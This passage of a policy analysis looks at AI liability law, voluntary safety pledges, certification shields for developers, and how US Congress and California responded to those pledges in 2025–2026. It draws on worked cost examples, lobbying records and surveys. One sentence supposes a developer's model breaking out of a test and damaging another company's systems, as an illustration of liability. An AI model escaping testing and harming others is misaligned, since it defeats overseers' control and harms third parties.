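The directive covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and the loss of personal data files, so it would suit many of the chatbot cases. But it does not cover purely financial losses, so the pensioner can't use it to recover her savings. Companies such as Hugging Face can't use it either, because only individuals can claim. A separate AI Liability Directive, which the Commission proposed in 2022, would have made it easier to prove carelessness and its consequences in national courts, including in countries where victims can claim for financial loss. The Commission gave up on it in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement.

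### Pledges as evidence

A company's voluntary pledge can gain legal force. The most familiar route is deception law, which Florida is using against OpenAI over its statements about safety. Another is securities law, under which Boeing paid $200 million in 2022 to settle charges that it had misled investors about the safety of the 737 MAX. But American courts often dismiss securities claims when the statements were too vague for an investor to rely on. Neither route does much for people harmed by a company they had no dealings with.

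Negligence law can protect strangers. When judges and juries decide what care was reasonable, they look at what similar companies do and what experts recommend. Wildeford describes how a promise that several companies make and keep can become best practice, which a victim can then hold another company to. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) argues that this has already happened to some extent. It draws on the 2023 White House commitments and a federal risk-management framework to conclude that accepted practice for frontier developers includes thorough records of safety testing and a plan to halt work on unacceptably risky systems. If courts agreed, a developer without such a plan could be negligent even if it had never signed a voluntary commitment.

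In the worked example, a pledge that raised the legal standard from $16 million to $46 million would cut expected harm by $190 million, provided that victims could sue and the developer could pay. The same pledge without legal force prevented none of that harm. This may be the best argument for pledges as a complement to binding rules, but it depends on companies carrying them out, because a pledge that most of the industry ignores is weak evidence of what the industry considers reasonable.

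It is less clear whether the prospect of lawsuits deters companies from making safety commitments. A developer that publishes a demanding policy gives victims a standard to measure it against, and one that reports its failures gives them evidence. Florida's motion relies heavily on incidents that OpenAI itself disclosed. A cautious lawyer might therefore advise a company to limit both what it promises and what it publishes. But a good safety record also helps in court. In the Raine case, OpenAI's defence cites the safety scorecard that it publishes. Under negligence, a company's lawyers can tell its managers that following best practice may save it from ruin. Ramakrishnan notes that they could not make this argument under strict liability. Nobody has measured which effect is stronger. Anthropic did not mention lawsuits among its reasons for weakening its promise to pause.

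Ramakrishnan suggests that legislatures impose extra damages on a developer that harms someone if it had not taken reasonable steps to discover and disclose the incident, or had not employed independent investigators. After a catastrophe, a developer might also owe more if it had omitted a precaution that a comparable developer used and that would probably have prevented the harm. Under that rule, a company couldn't protect itself by promising less than its rivals. Ramakrishnan doubts that these changes would fully overcome developers' reluctance to look for risks, and concludes that independent bodies need legal power to check developers before harm occurs.

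### Shields for certified developers

The opposite approach is to reduce developers' liability in exchange for safety measures. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, proposes that governments authorise private bodies to certify developers that meet a heightened standard of care. Joining would be voluntary. A certified developer would be protected from tort suits over its customers' misuse of its models, but civil rights, consumer protection and other laws would still apply.

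The shield is attractive because experts would set the standard in advance. In an ordinary negligence case, a jury may have to judge years later whether a company chose sensible tests while the field was changing every few months. Fathom, an organisation where Ball is a fellow, makes this argument against relying on lawsuits. Economically, the shield resembles a negligence rule with a known standard, since a developer that meets the standard owes nothing under either.

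The effect on safety depends on how much liability the developer escapes by joining. In the worked example, a developer that bears 5% of the harm expects to pay $26 million in safety spending and damages. It won't join a scheme that requires $46 million of care, because staying out is cheaper. It would join only if it expected to bear at least about 37% of the harm. It would, however, join a scheme that required just under $26 million, and expected harm would then fall from $200 million to about $74 million. So a shield can make outsiders safer even though it relieves the developer of damages. But a weak threat of liability can produce only a modest improvement, and victims of the remaining harm can no longer claim even the small share they might have recovered.

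If a lenient certifier accepted $5 million of spending on care, the developer would cut its spending from $16 million to that amount, and expected harm would rise to about $600 million. Ball wants several certifiers to compete, partly on cost, which gives them a reason to be lenient. He includes safeguards against this, with the government authorising and overseeing the certifiers. Certifiers would also have less reason to be lenient if they had to pay part of the damages when a developer they had approved caused harm.

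The shield covers only misuse by customers. If a developer's own model broke out of a test and damaged another company's systems, that company could still sue. Phishing is misuse by a customer, so the pensioner would lose any claim she had against a certified developer. She would probably have struggled to win in practice, and better filters might do more for her than a right to sue. But she would have no say in giving up her claim, so the government that authorises the certifiers would have to make sure that the safety gained in return is worth more.

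## Whether voluntary commitments delay law or prepare for it

Several of the liability reforms described above would need new statutes, as would an American licence for frontier models. A pledge can therefore matter by making such statutes more or less likely, as well as by changing what a company does. Critics say pledges reduce the pressure on governments to legislate, while defenders say they let companies test practices that the law can then adopt.

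The critics' claim fits the models in which firms do just enough to stop people lobbying, and people have used AI pledges to argue for self-regulation. When the White House announced its 2023 commitments, BBB National Programs (2023) wrote that they reaffirmed industry self-regulation as a viable solution. The Center for Data Innovation's *Starting With Private Sector Commitments Will Help the US* (2023) argued that governments and companies can write and refine such commitments much faster than laws. Safety policies also take up campaigners' time, according to the Center for AI Safety, which considered the policies useful but not worth most of the AI safety movement's political effort.

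### The day of the accord

On 29 September 2026 Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, asked the Senate to pass the Warner–Schatz bill, which would create an AI Safety Board with enforceable standards. He asked for unanimous consent, which a single senator can block (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*). Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the commerce committee, objected. Later that day the White House published its accord with the six companies.

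Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026) gives Cruz's reasons. He thought the bill gave too much authority to the board and the Department of Commerce, and wanted a role for "independent judges". He also wanted a federal law to deal with the "patchwork" of state laws, and warned against legislating hastily during a race with China. None of these reasons involves the accord.

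Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, came closer to using the accord as a substitute for law. Outside the White House, he did not commit to any legislation and promoted the industry's "statement of principles", with its layers of internal and external review. When a reporter asked Trump why the public should trust technology leaders to regulate themselves, he answered, "Because they're outstanding people." Basu reports that Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

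The administration already preferred voluntary arrangements. Its Executive Order 14409 had set up a voluntary review of frontier models before release. *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026), from Senator Mark Warner's office, records that five Democratic senators complained in August that the standards were opaque. The accord gave Johnson and Trump something to cite, but there is no sign that either would have supported a law if the accord had not existed.

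### Why the order of events proves little

The Senate's main effort had stalled before the accord appeared. Cruz had been negotiating a bill on catastrophic risks with Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, and John Thune, the Republican majority leader. On 10 September, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that insiders saw it as the only bill with a chance before 2027. A day later, *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026) described a dispute over how far the bill should go. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that the negotiators also disagreed about who should run the safety tests.

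*Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported early on 29 September, before the executives met Trump, that the talks were at a standstill and the committee would not act before the November election. Cruz said this frustrated him. He was also willing to block bills on subjects the accord did not cover. The next day he stopped a fellow Republican's bill to let people sue over AI deepfakes, according to Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026).

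This timing doesn't rule out that the accord delayed legislation either. Senators may have known it was coming and pushed less hard for a law in advance. The summer's breaches also gave companies a reason to sign something and legislators a reason to propose bills, so the accord and the bills would have appeared together even if neither affected the other.

Companies may also tend to sign pledges when a law is already likely. Three days after the signing, Gold (2026) wrote in *The AI industry balances Trump and a changing Washington* that industry leaders were bracing for a Democratic Congress. If companies sign pledges because they expect a law, laws will often follow pledges, even if each pledge delays the law by a year.

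The absence of a law by December is also very weak evidence that the accord delayed one. Suppose Congress had a 10% chance of passing a frontier AI law in 2026 without the accord, and the accord either cut that to 5% or made no difference. Congress would probably pass nothing in either case. Someone who started out thinking the two possibilities equally likely should, after seeing no law, raise their estimate that the accord halved the chance from 50% to only about 51%.

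A better test is whether Congress acted on a harm that companies had already pledged to address. It did on sexual deepfakes. Companies made commitments about AI-generated sexual images in September 2024, and Trump signed the Take It Down Act in May 2025. The act, sponsored by Cruz and Klobuchar, makes it a crime to knowingly publish intimate images without consent, including AI fakes, and gives platforms 48 hours to remove them. Biometric Update's *US lawmaker advances new AI regulation bill amid battles over oversight* reports that the act passed the House 409 to 2, after the Senate had approved it by unanimous consent.

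So a pledge doesn't always stop a law, even one that protects people who never bought the product. But this was an easy case because the victims were visible, almost nobody would defend the conduct, and the law put few duties on the developers of image models, focusing instead on platforms and people who post images. The bill also existed before the pledge.

### The fight over state laws

Congress can block binding rules by stopping states from enforcing theirs. In 2025 the House passed a ten-year ban on most state AI laws as part of a budget bill. The Senate removed it in July by 99 votes to 1. The margin exaggerates the opposition, since Senator Ted Cruz, who had led the push for the ban, voted to remove it once it was clear he would lose. Still, after two years of voluntary commitments, senators were not persuaded that state laws were unnecessary.

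Attempts to override state AI laws continued in September 2025, when Cruz released a "light-touch" framework that could do so, as Roll Call's *Ted Cruz looks to advance Trump AI strategy with new framework* (2025) describes. That December Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The draft that Cruz, Klobuchar and Thune were discussing in 2026 would also have overridden state laws, but it would have replaced them with a federal duty of care and let the government block unsafe models.

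An override's effect on people outside the industry therefore depends on what replaces the state laws. If nothing does, only the companies' pledges remain. OpenAI proposed something close to this in a March 2025 submission to the White House, asking for relief from state rules on frontier models for companies that entered a voluntary partnership with the federal government. This is good written evidence for the critics' claim, since a leading developer offered voluntary cooperation in exchange for fewer binding rules. Congress did not accept the offer.

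### From company document to legal duty

The published safety policy best supports the defenders' claim. In the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), Holden Karnofsky recalls helping to develop the underlying idea in 2023 and privately encouraging companies to adopt it. Anthropic published the first such policy that September, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed.

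In May 2024 the practice became a joint pledge. The text from the AI Seoul Summit (2024) allowed companies to change their approach later if they publicly explained why.

California turned the Seoul promise into law in September 2025. SB 53 makes publishing a safety policy and explaining any changes to it a legal duty, with a deadline and a fine for noncompliance. In the law's findings, legislators noted that major developers had already adopted such policies voluntarily as a best practice, but that not all of them reported enough to protect the public. This reference to the voluntary practice is much better evidence that it helped lead to the law than the fact that it came first. When Anthropic endorsed the bill, it also said that the requirements would formalise what it and other developers already did.

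The European code requires a similar document. Under the AI Act, the code's drafters had to take international approaches into account, and the Seoul text was the most prominent one when they started work. The Commission had proposed the AI Act in 2021, before the pledges, so the pledges did not prompt the law. They seem to have influenced the form of one duty within it.

| Stage | What the developer does | Does it have to stop if the risk is too high? | Who can enforce it? |
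|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's policy, 2023 | Publishes its own thresholds and safeguards | Yes, by its own promise | Anthropic |
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | Promises to publish such a policy | Yes, by its own promise | Each company |
| European code, 2025 | Writes a policy and sends it to the AI Office | Yes, if it signs the code's safety chapter | The Commission, under the AI Act |
| SB 53, 2025 | Publishes a policy and follows it | Only if its own policy requires it | California's attorney general |

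California adopted the documentation requirements but not the promise to stop, which would have cost developers the most. In 2024 its legislature had passed a stricter bill, SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to take reasonable care against catastrophic harm and to hire outside auditors. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, objecting that it focused on a model's size regardless of how risky its use was.

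So a year later California required the practice that companies had already tried, but not the duties they had not accepted. Defenders of voluntary commitments can fairly call this preparation. But the same history also fits a less flattering account, in which a pledge shows how much regulation the industry will tolerate and legislators settle for that. Newsom's stated reasons don't show which account is right, and nobody knows what California would have passed without company policies to copy.

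### What developers say and what they lobby for

Developers often ask for regulation. ABC News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) reported in mid-September that technology executives were calling for it while Trump and Congress were in no hurry. Lobbying records give some idea of how much regulation matters to developers. OpenAI's spending on federal lobbying rose from $260,000 in 2023 to $1.76 million in 2024, and Anthropic's from $280,000 to $720,000. Meta, which lobbies on many other subjects, spent more than $24 million in 2024. American disclosure forms list the bills a company lobbied on but not which side it took, so its letters, endorsements and donations are more informative about its position.

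| Company | What it has said | What it has lobbied for or done | Do they agree? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Sam Altman asked senators in 2023 for an agency to license powerful models | Opposed SB 1047; asked for relief from state rules in 2025; proposed a federal law in 2026 | Partly: it wants federal rules, but much lighter ones than a licence |
| Anthropic | Developers need binding rules on transparency | Got SB 1047 softened, then said its benefits probably outweighed its costs; opposed the ban on state laws; endorsed SB 53 | Mostly |
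| Google | Sundar Pichai wrote in 2020 that AI is too important not to regulate | Opposed SB 1047; asked for federal rules to override state ones; signed the European code with reservations | Partly |
| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg told senators in 2023 that Congress should support both innovation and safeguards | Opposed SB 1047; refused to sign the European code; funded state election campaigns | On innovation more than on safeguards |
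| xAI | Elon Musk has long called for an AI regulator | Musk backed SB 1047; xAI signed the European code's safety chapter only, and sued California over a law on disclosing training data | On safety rules, yes; on disclosure, no |

OpenAI's 2026 proposal shows how a company can sincerely support a law and also benefit from it. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) describes the proposal as "reverse federalism". Congress would copy California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and a pending Illinois bill, SB 315, into federal law and bar the states from going further. That would extend binding duties to developers nationwide, but it would also stop California from adding the duties it left out in 2025.

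Companies that want stricter rules can also delay a bill. Newsquawk's *US Senators Thune (R), Cruz (R) and Klobuchar (D)*, citing Punchbowl's unnamed sources, reported that the three senators had been close to proposing their bill when disagreements with Anthropic put it on hold. The item does not explain the disagreements, so it is unclear from the report whether Anthropic wanted a stronger or weaker bill.

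Much more money has gone into elections. Leading the Future, a political group whose backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said it had raised $125 million in 2025. It supports a single national framework for AI, and its first target was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act. Meta set aside another $65 million for state races. On the other side, Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards.

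This spending is another reason to be careful about blaming pledges for the lack of a federal law. A company that wants to avoid regulation can both sign a pledge and fund a campaign against a bill's sponsor, and the campaign may well do more to prevent regulation.

### The Cato Institute's case

The libertarian case for the accord allows for some legislation. Londoño of the Cato Institute gave the accord a qualified welcome on 13 October. Four days earlier, in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, Londoño (2026) had accepted that a federal framework could be good for consumers and industry. His condition was that it override state laws, because he considers a patchwork of rules "costly, confusing, and self-defeating".

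Conflicting state rules waste money that a developer could spend on safety, and this hurts a small company more than it hurts Google. But the state rules for frontier models differ fairly little so far, since the amended RAISE Act closely follows SB 53. The cost of complying with both is a weak reason to override them before Congress has agreed on a replacement.

The Atlantic Council's *What could make AI self-regulation work?* (2026) differs on what the accord lacks, arguing that self-regulation will work only with binding enforcement or federal oversight behind it. A single federal statute could meet this condition as well as Londoño's, which concerns how many governments make the rules.

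### What experts and the public want

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-round survey of 272 experts, conducted in late 2025. It used the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and then revise their answers. The experts considered AI users and other affected people the most vulnerable to the risks. They assigned the most responsibility for addressing those risks to developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies.

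The study defined "responsible" broadly, to cover who is able to address a risk, who ought to, and whose failure to act would let the harm happen. An expert who gives developers a high rating may want them to make better pledges or may want a law that compels them, so the ratings aren't evidence for either approach. The study does conclude that incentives are misaligned when the people responsible for a risk are not the ones vulnerable to it, which is much the same problem as external harm.

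The experts also judged that 18 of 24 risks each had at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, such as more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, within five years if organisations and governments continued their existing practices. With practical safeguards in place, they put five risks at that level. Saeri and colleagues stress that these figures summarise beliefs and are not measured frequencies. Commonwealth Bank of Australia paid for the study and reviewed its design, but had no influence on the analysis.

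The public also leans towards more rules. In a Gallup survey of 3,128 American adults in April and May 2025, 80% chose keeping rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, while 9% chose developing AI as fast as possible even if that meant fewer rules. In a Pew Research Center survey of 5,410 adults in August 2024, 58% worried more that the government would not go far enough in regulating AI, and 21% worried more that it would go too far.

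Both polls came before the breaches of 2026 and the accord. Neither asked people to choose between a law and a voluntary commitment, and Gallup's question mentioned only one drawback of rules, slower development. Polls can show what people want or expect, which legislators have good reason to care about, but 80 per cent support for safety rules is not evidence that the rules would reduce accidents.

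### The next Congress

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026 and take control in January. They plan bills that would require independent testing of advanced models, strengthen consumer protection and clarify when developers are liable for harm, according to a Reuters report relayed by EconoTimes (*Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability*, 2026). Cruz will no longer chair the commerce committee or control which bills it considers.

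Passing a law will still take Republican votes. Most bills need 60 of the 100 senators to end debate, and overriding a presidential veto takes two-thirds of both chambers. Some Republicans may be willing. Josh Hawley of Missouri has called for mandatory testing before release, and in mid-September he and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal were pressing for a vote on their own bill, as Solender (2026) reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*. Londoño (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, also sees an opening. An obvious bargain would give Democrats compulsory testing and Republicans an override of state laws.

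The accord could supply some of the wording for a law. On the day of the signing, Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, suggested finding out which "self-imposed regs" companies could work within and building some form of certification on them. If Congress wrote the accord's auditors and board committees into law, a regulator could penalise a company that had neither. But if Congress also copied the accord's test of whether controls are "operating as intended", each developer would still decide what its controls were meant to do.
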